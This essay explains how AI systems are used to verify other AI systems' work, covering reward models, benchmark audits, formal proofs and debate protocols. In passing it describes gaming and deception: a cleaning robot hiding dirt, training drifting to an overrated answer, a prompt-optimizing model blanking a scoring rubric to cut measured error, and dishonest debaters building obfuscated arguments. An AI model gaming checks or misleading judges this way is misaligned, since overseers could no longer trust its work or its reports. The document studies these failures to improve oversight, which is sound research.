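# Delegating the verification of AI systems to other AI systems

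## What it means to let AI check AI

Delegated verification means using one AI system to check the work of another. A language model writes a program, a summary or a proof, and a second model (sometimes a copy of the first) reads the result and decides whether it is good enough to use. Developers may use these decisions to filter finished work before it reaches a customer or a codebase, or to train a model so that it becomes more likely to produce work that passes. In both cases, a machine makes a judgement that a person used to make, which raises the question of when people can rely on it.

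### Too much to read and too hard to judge

People fall behind AI systems in both volume and skill, and the shortfall in volume is easier to see. Osmani (2026) observes in *Agentic Code Review* that code review, in which one programmer reads another's changes before they enter a shared codebase, used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. A coding agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. In science, publications were outgrowing the pool of reviewers even before generative AI arrived, according to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), and models that draft manuscripts widen the gap. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), human review fails when reviewers or deploying organizations answer for errors, review capacity grows slowly, and anyone can easily submit more. If the volume stays above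 capacity, review becomes nominal, meaning that a person still approves each item without really examining it.

People may lack the skill to check an AI's work, not just the time. A reader with a week to spare may still be unable to tell whether a long proof is right, or whether medical advice rests on sound research. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes the cost of frequent human evaluation from the complexity of the behaviour that people have to evaluate. The two problems have different remedies. If a person lacks only time, she can still work out the right answer for any item she picks, so she can spot-check an AI verifier and learn how often it errs. If she lacks the skill, extra time does not help, and her spot checks are no better than guesses.

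The volume of AI output may well become a problem for human oversight before its difficulty does. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that volume threatens to overwhelm oversight long before experts become unable to understand the output. They quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. This evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from a company with plenty of experts.

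Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, and the term has carried both meanings. It goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want a result that would please the user after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training run, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. It may then learn to sweep the mess under the rug. The user is able to judge the office but doesn't have time to do it often, so the paper proposes showing the agent its true reward on a small fraction of occasions and letting it learn which of the quicker signals predict that reward.

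Six years later, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined "scalable oversight" as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The overseer of such a system might not recognize a good answer, however much time or money went into checking it. Later papers, including *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), often credit the 2016 paper with the 2022 meaning, so a claim of progress on "scalable oversight" can refer to either problem.

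### Terms and a baseline count

The generator is the AI system that produces the work. A verifier is any person, program or model that decides whether the work is acceptable, including a test suite that runs a program and reports pass or fail. A judge is a verifier that reads an answer, a critique or a debate between models and then gives a verdict. A critic is a model that looks for faults and reports them to a judge. Ground truth is the correct verdict, known independently of the verifier under test. A false acceptance occurs when a verifier approves faulty work, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects sound work.

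Ground truth is often scarcer than it looks. For *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on AI judges in commercial use, Wahi (2026) needed reference scores for the quality of code in 54 directories. Senior engineers scored 15 of them, and a model scored the other 39 after Wahi had tuned it to within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. Any judge tested against these scores is therefore measured mostly against another model, as the report acknowledges.

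If a generator produces 1,000 pieces of work, 100 of them faulty, a verifier that catches 90% of the faulty pieces and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones will accept 10 faulty pieces and reject 45 sound ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound work | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Faulty work | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

The verifier accepts 865 pieces of work, of which 10 are faulty, so the check reduces the share of faulty work from 10% to 1.2%. The verifier also wrongly rejects 45 pieces, a third of everything it rejects.

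In general, if a fraction p of the work is faulty, the verifier catches a fraction c of the faults, and it wrongly rejects a fraction r of the sound work, then the faulty share of what it accepts is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − r)].

By this formula, the quality of accepted work depends on the generator as well as the verifier. If half of the 1,000 pieces are faulty, the same verifier accepts 525, of which 50 (9.5%) are faulty. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide. The verifier in the table judges 945 of the 1,000 pieces correctly, but a rule of accepting everything would judge 900 correctly.

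The count depends on the 90% being a fixed property of the verifier. In practice, the figure drops when the generator's faults are ones the verifier also tends to overlook, and it can drop when the generator learns from the verdicts.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward derives from people's preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this. OpenAI first trained a model to imitate example answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which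 output they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. So even in RLHF, the reward during training comes from a model of people's preferences rather than directly from people.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) also removes people from the ranking. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers. The assistant generated two responses to a prompt that invited harm. A model received the pair as a multiple-choice question and picked the response that better fitted a principle from a short written list (the "constitution"). The researchers combined many such choices with human judgements of helpfulness to train a preference model, which supplied the reward. People oversaw harmlessness only through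 the roughly ten principles, written in plain English. A later variant in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) skips the preference model and uses an existing language model's scores directly as the reward.

AI and human verdicts contain different kinds of error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offers the rule of thumb that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI preference data have low noise and high bias. Noise largely cancels out over many examples, but bias consistently pushes in the same direction, so a model trained on the data learns it.

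This is why a verdict in a training loop faces more pressure than a verdict that someone uses once. The general principle is Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example with numbers. A model answers a prompt in one of three ways:

| | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Reward |
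|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Answer 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Answer 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature that answer 3 has a lot of. It works well enough as a one-off check, because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the overrated one, answer 3, comes up only twice in a hundred tries. But training shifts probability towards the answer with the highest reward, which is answer 3. If all the probability ends up there, the average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.64 while average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.40.

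The same thing happens in the baseline count if acceptance is the reward, since the 10 accepted faulty pieces receive the same reward as the 855 sound ones. A filter would only let those 10 through, whereas training on that reward leads the model to produce more like them.

Wahi reports a case in which one model rated code from 1 to 5 and a second model repeatedly rewrote the first one's instructions, keeping whichever version brought the ratings closest to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The rating model then returned prose with no scores, and the surrounding software filled every gap with a default 3, which was closer to the human average than the original ratings had been. Measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the empty instructions. This is one incident in one engineer's systems, and the weak point was the software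 around the rating model, but no component had malfunctioned, and the search had found an easier way to improve the score.

### Three degrees of delegation

How much we rely on an AI verifier depends on which parts of the checking people still do. In assisted checking, a person gives the verdict with help from AI. Bowman and colleagues tested a simple version of this. Participants chatted with a language model that often made mistakes while they answered hard multiple-choice questions, either from specialist exams or about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. With its help, they beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The result is encouraging, but it rests on four people per task, after the researchers excluded a fifth person on each task who did better unaided than the model.

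Help from an AI can also mislead human raters. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, a Google DeepMind researcher who works on an AI fact-checking assistant explains that raters may do better overall with the assistant but worse than they would alone on the items it gets wrong, which is a sign that they trust it too much. If they still make mistakes on items it gets right, they trust it too little.

In sampled checking, AI gives the verdict and people examine a portion of the results. If a fraction p of items is faulty, n random draws have a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of including at least one fault. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to plan audits of whether researchers understand their AI-written work. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of catching at least one failure, while at 5% the same chance takes 90 audits. In the baseline count, faults make up 1.2% of accepted work,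 so a 90% chance of finding even one takes about 200 draws. Auditing a good verifier therefore takes more samples than auditing a bad one. These figures also assume that the person checking the sample can recognize a fault when they see it.

In closed checking, only other AI systems check the AI verifier, and nobody routinely establishes ground truth. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who saw no choice but to have one instance of a model read another's output. Some firms may already be close to this. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a vendor-sponsored survey in which 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. People may also read some of that code.

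An organization can shift gradually from assisted to closed checking without deciding to. The human reviewer stays in the process, but as her queue grows, she eventually signs off on the assistant's verdicts without checking them herself.

### The case for and the case against

One argument for delegation is that nobody will read everything carefully, so the realistic choice is between AI verifiers and human approval that means little. Verifying is also generally easier than producing, as *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, maintains. A developer who cannot write an optimal sorting algorithm can still verify that one works. A verifier may therefore be useful even if it is weaker than the generator, and it can improve as models improve. Bai and colleagues see AI supervision as a possible route to overseeing very capable systems, provided the supervisor's abilities grow in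 proportion to those of the system it supervises and the supervisor stays aligned with its developers' goals. Even an imperfect verifier can help. The one in the baseline count lets one fault in ten through and still cuts the faulty share by a factor of more than eight.

The case against delegation is that such an improvement may be only apparent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of false confidence if the AI that checks the work fails in the same ways as the AI that does it, because the measured share of verified work can then look stable while the real share falls. The 90% in the baseline count is known only by comparison with ground truth, which people stop producing when they stop checking. Training an AI against the checker also amounts to a search for the errors the checker misses. Bai and colleagues themselves caution that scaling supervision in this way further automates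 decisions and quite possibly obscures them. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI review cannot replace people who understand the work without proof that it is adequate.

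## When checking work is easier than doing it

The case for delegation starts from the premise that a verifier can check work it could not have produced. For example, solving a hard Sudoku puzzle can take an hour of trial and error, but someone who knows the digits and lacks the skill to solve it can still check a finished grid by looking for repeats in its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

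Computer science has an exact version of this idea. A logical formula with 50 variables, each either true or false, has 2^50 possible combinations of values, about a million billion. For the hardest formulas, every known method of determining whether any combination makes the formula true takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. But anyone given a combination that works can confirm it in a single pass through the formula. Problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly form a class called NP, and problems it can solve quickly form a class called P. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, which would mean that some solutions are harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it.

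The advantage doesn't extend to every claim. A working combination proves that a formula has a solution, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that works for every formula with no solution, unless the checker can question the prover, as in an interactive proof. The same asymmetry appears in ordinary work such as programming, where one failing input proves that a program has a bug but no single input can prove that it has none. A verifier can often justify rejecting work by pointing to a fault, but accepting work means vouching that it has no faults, which is much harder to establish.

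### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. A proof that passes has no gaps in its logic, however long it is and whoever wrote it.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and the model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean. This does no harm because Lean's kernel checks the proofs, whereas a model's approval of its own work would normally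 be weak evidence.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended, because the kernel checks only the proof. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 when both are natural numbers, so a theorem that involves subtraction can look right but state something other than what was intended. Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading the proof.

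### Two claims about checking

People who argue about delegation often confuse "checking is easier than doing" with "checking is easy." Suppose a program took 1,000 hours to write and a reviewer would need 10 hours to find a security flaw in it. Checking is then a hundred times easier than writing, but a reviewer with only one hour will probably miss the flaw. When checking is easier than doing, it makes sense to spend scarce expert time reviewing work instead of redoing it. But people can rely on the verdict only if the verifier has enough time and skill to do the check.

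Checking work is not always easier than doing it. In the discussion under John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), one commenter points out that a programmer can stick to techniques she understands when writing her own code, but must deal with whatever techniques the author chose when reviewing someone else's. In experiments with AI critics, the gap between a generator's ability to do the work and its ability to check it did not predict when the critics would help.

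### Christiano, Wentworth and the refrigerator

Wentworth wrote the essay to explain why he and Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, expect different things from AI. Both work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. According to Wentworth, Christiano believes that people can generally verify solutions without much difficulty. If that is true, delegation works in most fields, and humanity can hand much of alignment research to AI systems.

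Wentworth disagrees, citing household products as evidence. He expects that if he picked an object in his house at random, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find a flaw that he had never noticed and that would have been worth paying extra to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have no incentive to fix them. He expects outsourced alignment research to go wrong in the same way, because the people who commission it don't know what to look for. He sees almost no chance that Christiano is right about verification, but still a significant chance that outsourcing most alignment work succeeds.

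The evidence from household products is an impression, and Wentworth agrees that testing it properly would take a lot of resources. One commenter has the opposite impression, finding more clever design in popular products the more he learns about them. The argument is also about whether checking is easy, rather than whether it is easier than doing the work. A hidden fault in a refrigerator shows that checking is harder than doing only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would take less effort than finding the fault.

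A defender of delegation can also argue that the choice doesn't depend much on how easy checking is. If AI progress continues whatever safety researchers do, each generation of systems will bring new problems. Help from the current generation improves the odds with the next one if the current systems are trustworthy, and if they aren't, people working alone were unlikely to succeed anyway. This is a decent argument for using the help, but it provides no estimate of how good the help will be. It also depends on the pace of AI progress being fixed, even though people's inability to check the work would be a reason to slow down.

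In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth argued that outsourcing mental work usually goes badly when the client could not have done the work herself. Jonathan Paulson replied that this proves too much, since most white-collar jobs consist of such work and Tim Cook could not design an iPhone. Wentworth answered that successful outsourcing usually has another explanation: the client could have done each piece herself, or she is buying a standard product whose quality other experts police, or nobody really needs the work to succeed. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, hired a developer to write a customer database and got a mess. Simon Fischer objected that nobody needs to know how to code to see that software is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed, and said that his uncle had noticed the problems. But his uncle could not tell a competent developer from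 an incompetent one beforehand, so being able to recognize a bad product did not get him a good one.

Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, listed achievements that were hard to engineer but easy to evaluate. Anyone could see that the Apollo 11 astronauts had landed on the Moon and come back, and a conventional trial could show that an mRNA vaccine worked. A leader with no expertise can get such results by offering a reward. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because his century had no standard way to test whether a medicine worked. DirectedEvolution and Wentworth largely agreed that alignment research has no such test at present. Wentworth proposes that people first understand the subject better, so that they can check more kinds of AI work.

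The examples on both sides are compatible. A buyer can see that a phone makes calls, but not that its battery will fail in two years. People check the properties they know how to test, and faults remain in the rest.

### Where mechanical checkers stop

Software tests have the same limit, and OpenAI measured it in 2026. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies used to track their models' progress. Each task comes from a reported problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and the code and writes a fix, which must pass tests that the model never sees. Some tests check that the problem is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken.

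For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks, and OpenAI concluded that these tests reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a sound fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covers a single bug, while its tests cover three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

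The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because its model found them hard. If the other 362 tasks are all sound, about 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. That is still a lot, because OpenAI had built the benchmark two years earlier by having three engineers check every task for this kind of fault. Some models passed the unfair tests anyway, helped by what they had seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning recalled from the project's later release notes a parameter that the tests required but the task description never clearly asked for.

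OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its advice. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Of these, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken and a team of engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI put the overall rate at about 30%. An outside audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

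Some of the SWE-bench Pro tests had the opposite problem and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the AI-assisted review did so in only 4.1%, so the review was weakest on the faults that cause false acceptances. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must be passing broken ones that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Lax tests, lucky guesses or remembered answers could explain that.

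The tests in both benchmarks ran as written, but they failed as checks because they did not describe what a user would want from the fix. Fuller descriptions are possible, though another comment under Wentworth's essay notes that stating what a program should do in a language a formal checker accepts can take as much work as writing the program.

### 722 manuscripts, some with formal proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports Lean proofs for 127 of the 372 problems. For the other results, readers have to follow the argument themselves or trust someone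 who has.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. Lean's kernel catches this kind of error, which a tired reader can miss. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. The three withdrawals don't give an error rate for the remaining manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned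 about the results that have no Lean proof.

In February, OpenAI published informal proof attempts for ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such work is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after experts commented, OpenAI considered at least five of the ten likely to be correct and no longer stood by one it had been confident about.

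An AI verifier does not obviously solve the problem. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the October results and being told that at least one of the prominent ones was "a serious hallucination". Nobody can tell whether the model caught a real error or rejected a correct result until experts or a Lean proof settle the matter.

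The release also complicates the comparison between checking and doing. The model needed the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result, while Hindustan Times expects that mathematicians will need years to work out what the papers achieve. Mowshowitz titles a section of his article "Verification or Evaluation Is Not Always Easier Than Generation". For any one mathematician, reading a proof is probably still easier than finding it, since experts had failed to solve many of these problems for decades. But the model now finds the proofs and mathematicians check them, and a fast generator can produce results faster than a slow verifier can check them, even if each would find checking easier than generating.

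### Oversight as a budget

Because review takes time, oversight can be treated as a budget of reviewer hours. A developer has a limited number of hours to divide among the AI actions under review, and the more time reviewers have for each action, the subtler the faults they can catch.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pieces of work are faulty, as in the baseline count. A reviewer would find 60 of the faults within 15 minutes of work on a piece, another 30 within two hours, and the last 10 only after two weeks (these figures are invented). She doesn't know in advance which pieces are faulty, so she spends the same time on each.

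| Time per piece | Total hours | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 500 | 60 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 90 |
| 2 weeks (80 hours) | 80,000 | 100 |

One person would need about 40 years to catch the last ten faults. An AI assistant that cut the two-hour inspection to 30 minutes would let her catch 90 faults in the original 500 hours, even if it found nothing she could not have found alone. But if the generator's output grew tenfold and her hours stayed the same, she would have three minutes for each piece and would miss most of the faults.

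Checking work is probably usually easier than doing it when the AI systems being checked are not much more capable than people. Few faults would go unnoticed if the project's whole staff investigated a single action, but many can be missed in the few minutes of review that an action normally gets. A quick first check can make better use of review time by picking out suspicious actions for longer review. Delay also limits how much review is practical, because an agent that has to wait for approval before each risky step gets less done. Some faults are so subtle that no practical amount of review time would expose them. Adding reviewers doesn't help with these faults, and the verifier needs a different method or more skill.

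### From proofs to long-term consequences

Kinds of work differ in how much a modest budget can settle.

| Kind of work | What a quick check can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the statement is the intended one, and whether it matters |
| Code with tests | How the program behaves on the tested inputs | Everything the tests leave out |
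| Experiment | Whether the analysis is consistent and the data look plausible | Whether the result is true |
| Research judgement | Whether the stated reasons make sense | Whether the chosen direction is a good one |
| Long-term consequences | Very little | The outcome, and often its cause |

Reading a paper more closely soon stops helping to verify an experiment. One example, from the discussion under Wentworth's essay, is a biology paper on inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for clumsily invented data or for signs that the researchers tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. But the paper doesn't contain enough information to show that the result is correct, so someone may have to repeat the experiment.

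Research judgement often lacks even that remedy. Christiano and Wentworth have both followed the alignment debate for years and still disagree about something as basic as how hard it is to check an answer. Several commenters took their disagreement as evidence for Wentworth's side.

Long-term consequences arrive too late to guide the decision, and even then they may be hard to interpret. In another example from the discussion, 100 workers each build one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is wrong. The product launches and fails, but the worker who built one of the connectors still can't tell whether her part caused the failure.

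Much alignment research belongs in the last two rows because its value depends on how future systems behave, but some of it is easier to check. DirectedEvolution had ChatGPT propose safety methods and then look for ways to defeat them. A person can often confirm that an attack works even if they couldn't have thought of it.

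## How debate lets a weak judge check a stronger system

When one AI system gives an answer, a second can point out faults that a human judge can recognize once shown. The first system can respond to the criticism and the second can reply, until they reach a disagreement small enough for the judge to settle. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Most of the theory since then concerns when the judge can trust the outcome.

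### The protocol

Two debaters, which can be copies of one model, each answer the same question, and their answers may match. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. Each debater gains whatever reward the other loses. After training, users can take a model's opening answer without running a debate.

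In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue over where the judge should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument, so other considerations, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, don't come up. A debater loses if it switches to a new answer, such as Hawaii.

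All the points and counterpoints about a question form a tree, which is usually too large to show to anyone. A debate follows one path through it. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the end of that path shows which side the whole tree supports. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can't evaluate their moves, but can count the score at the end to see who won.

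Debate depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test in each setting, and experiments with human and AI judges have since produced mixed results.

### A dispute over 1,024 steps

Suppose a calculation has 1,024 steps, each of which applies a known rule to the previous result. One model, the claimant, states the final result. Another, the challenger, disputes it. The judge has time to carry out one step, but not all 1,024.

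The claimant gives the result after step 512, and the challenger says whether the error comes before or after that point. The debaters then do the same with the disputed half. Each round halves the number of disputed steps, so ten rounds narrow the dispute from 1,024 steps to one. The judge applies the rule to that step and sees who is right.

If the claimant went wrong at step 700, and every result from there on is wrong, the debate goes like this:

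| Round | Claimant gives the result after step | That result is | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | right | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | wrong | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | right | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | wrong | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | right | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | right | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | right | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | wrong | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | right | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | right | 700 |

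Lying about a midpoint doesn't help the claimant. The disputed stretch always starts from a correct result and ends in a wrong one, so at least one step inside it breaks the rule. If the midpoint is false, the first half contains such a step. If the claimant's original answer was right and the claimant reports every midpoint truthfully, every step passes the check and the challenger loses.

Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one round, so a calculation with a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The challenger's job is harder than the judge's because it must know which midpoints are right, which generally means running the calculation itself.

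### What the complexity result assumes

Computer scientists studied similar arrangements long before language models existed. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a much weaker verifier. The verifier should accept true claims and have only a small chance of accepting a false one, whatever the prover does. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any problem in a very large class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. One example is working out who would win a game of Go, limited to a certain number of moves, if both sides played perfectly.

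Shamir's proof needs an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that the main theorems about interactive proofs fail when a computation consults a black box such as human judgement. Making two provers compete avoids this problem.

To show what competition adds, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time. On its own, H can answer questions in P. If a model proposes a solution x and H checks it, they can answer questions in NP. A debate adds a reply y from an opponent. The claimant now wins a debate about question q if some x satisfies H whatever the opponent says, or in symbols

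∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all" and probably lets the judge decide harder problems. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE.

This theorem assumes optimal play, meaning each debater finds the best possible statement no matter how much computation that takes. The judge could settle a dispute over 2^100 steps in about 100 rounds, but no computer could run the calculation that would tell the challenger which half is wrong. The theorem also assumes that the judge applies H without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve all of PSPACE.

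### Debaters with limited computing power

Real debaters have limited computing power, so an honest one might lose because refuting a lie takes too long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed "doubly-efficient" protocols to fix this. For a problem that takes T steps to solve, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, which is little more than solving the problem alone would take. It is more likely to win than its opponent, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

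The simplest version replaces the ten rounds of halving with cross-examination. The claimant writes out all 1,024 steps, the challenger names one that breaks the rule, and the judge checks only that step. Cross-examination can also mean questioning separate copies of a debater that can't see each other's answers, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

Doubly-efficient debate also fixes a problem with random steps. If each of the 1,024 steps is a coin flip, a dishonest claimant can report heads every time. No single flip looks wrong, so halving the dispute never exposes the lie. In the new protocol, each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum decides the step. That fractional part is random as long as one debater picks its number at random, so neither debater can control the outcome.

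Human judgements are uncertain too. In one example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and has to leave out badly flawed studies. The claimant might estimate that three-quarters of people would find a serious flaw in one study. If the challenger disputes the estimate, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with it. The honest debater wins at least 60% of such debates, as long as small shifts in human opinion don't change the final answer much.

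The number of judgements is constant but large. The published proof sets the sample size for a disputed step at 192d² ln 100, where d is 150 times the calculation's sensitivity to shifts in opinion. With a sensitivity of 1, this comes to about 20 million judgements. A tighter proof might need far fewer, but no developer could afford to collect this many.

The protocol also requires the claimant to write out an argument that people could check in full, even though the judge reads only a small part of it. For a large change to a program, that could mean explaining every line. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an argument people can check may be far too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own argument is short.

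### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debaters can avoid writing everything out if they break a claim into subclaims and argue about only one of them. But in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics problems this way, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could say where the error was.

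RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long, illustrates the problem. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far beyond any known practical method. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can tell that at least one of these claims is false. But if it could reliably say which, it could use that ability to find the factors.

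A judge could learn to distrust arguments that rely on factoring, so Barnes and Christiano don't consider this example a real threat. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to dismiss because honest ones looked much the same. One honest argument contained about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a single claim.

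In the 1,024-step dispute, a challenger that has to guess in every round which half contains the flaw would reach the faulty step in only one debate out of 1,024. In all the others, the judge would see a sound step and side with the dishonest claimant. A dishonest challenger can exploit the same difficulty in locating flaws by insisting that a sound argument has one somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't overturn it.

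### Making the claimant find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shifts the burden of finding an error to the model making the claim. That model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and a second model, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then find a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim and eventually reaches one that a person can judge. The prover's reward depends on the size of the estimator's error, and the prover loses points if it gets the direction wrong.

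Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover says that one of these estimates is too low, it gains 0.1 points when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying the estimate is too high also gains nothing on average. The estimator can still reject the overall conclusion, because it can say that exactly one subclaim is false without identifying which one. An error that neither side can find therefore no longer helps the dishonest side.

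The estimator can also cast a little doubt on every part of a sound argument, and these small doubts can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The protocol therefore guarantees a reward to an honest prover only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong.

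For example, suppose that 20 of 30 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Critics would have to overturn five of the 20 favourable studies, a quarter of them, to undo the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 20%. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, so the same 5% chance of error in each subclaim could mean a 50% chance of a wrong conclusion.

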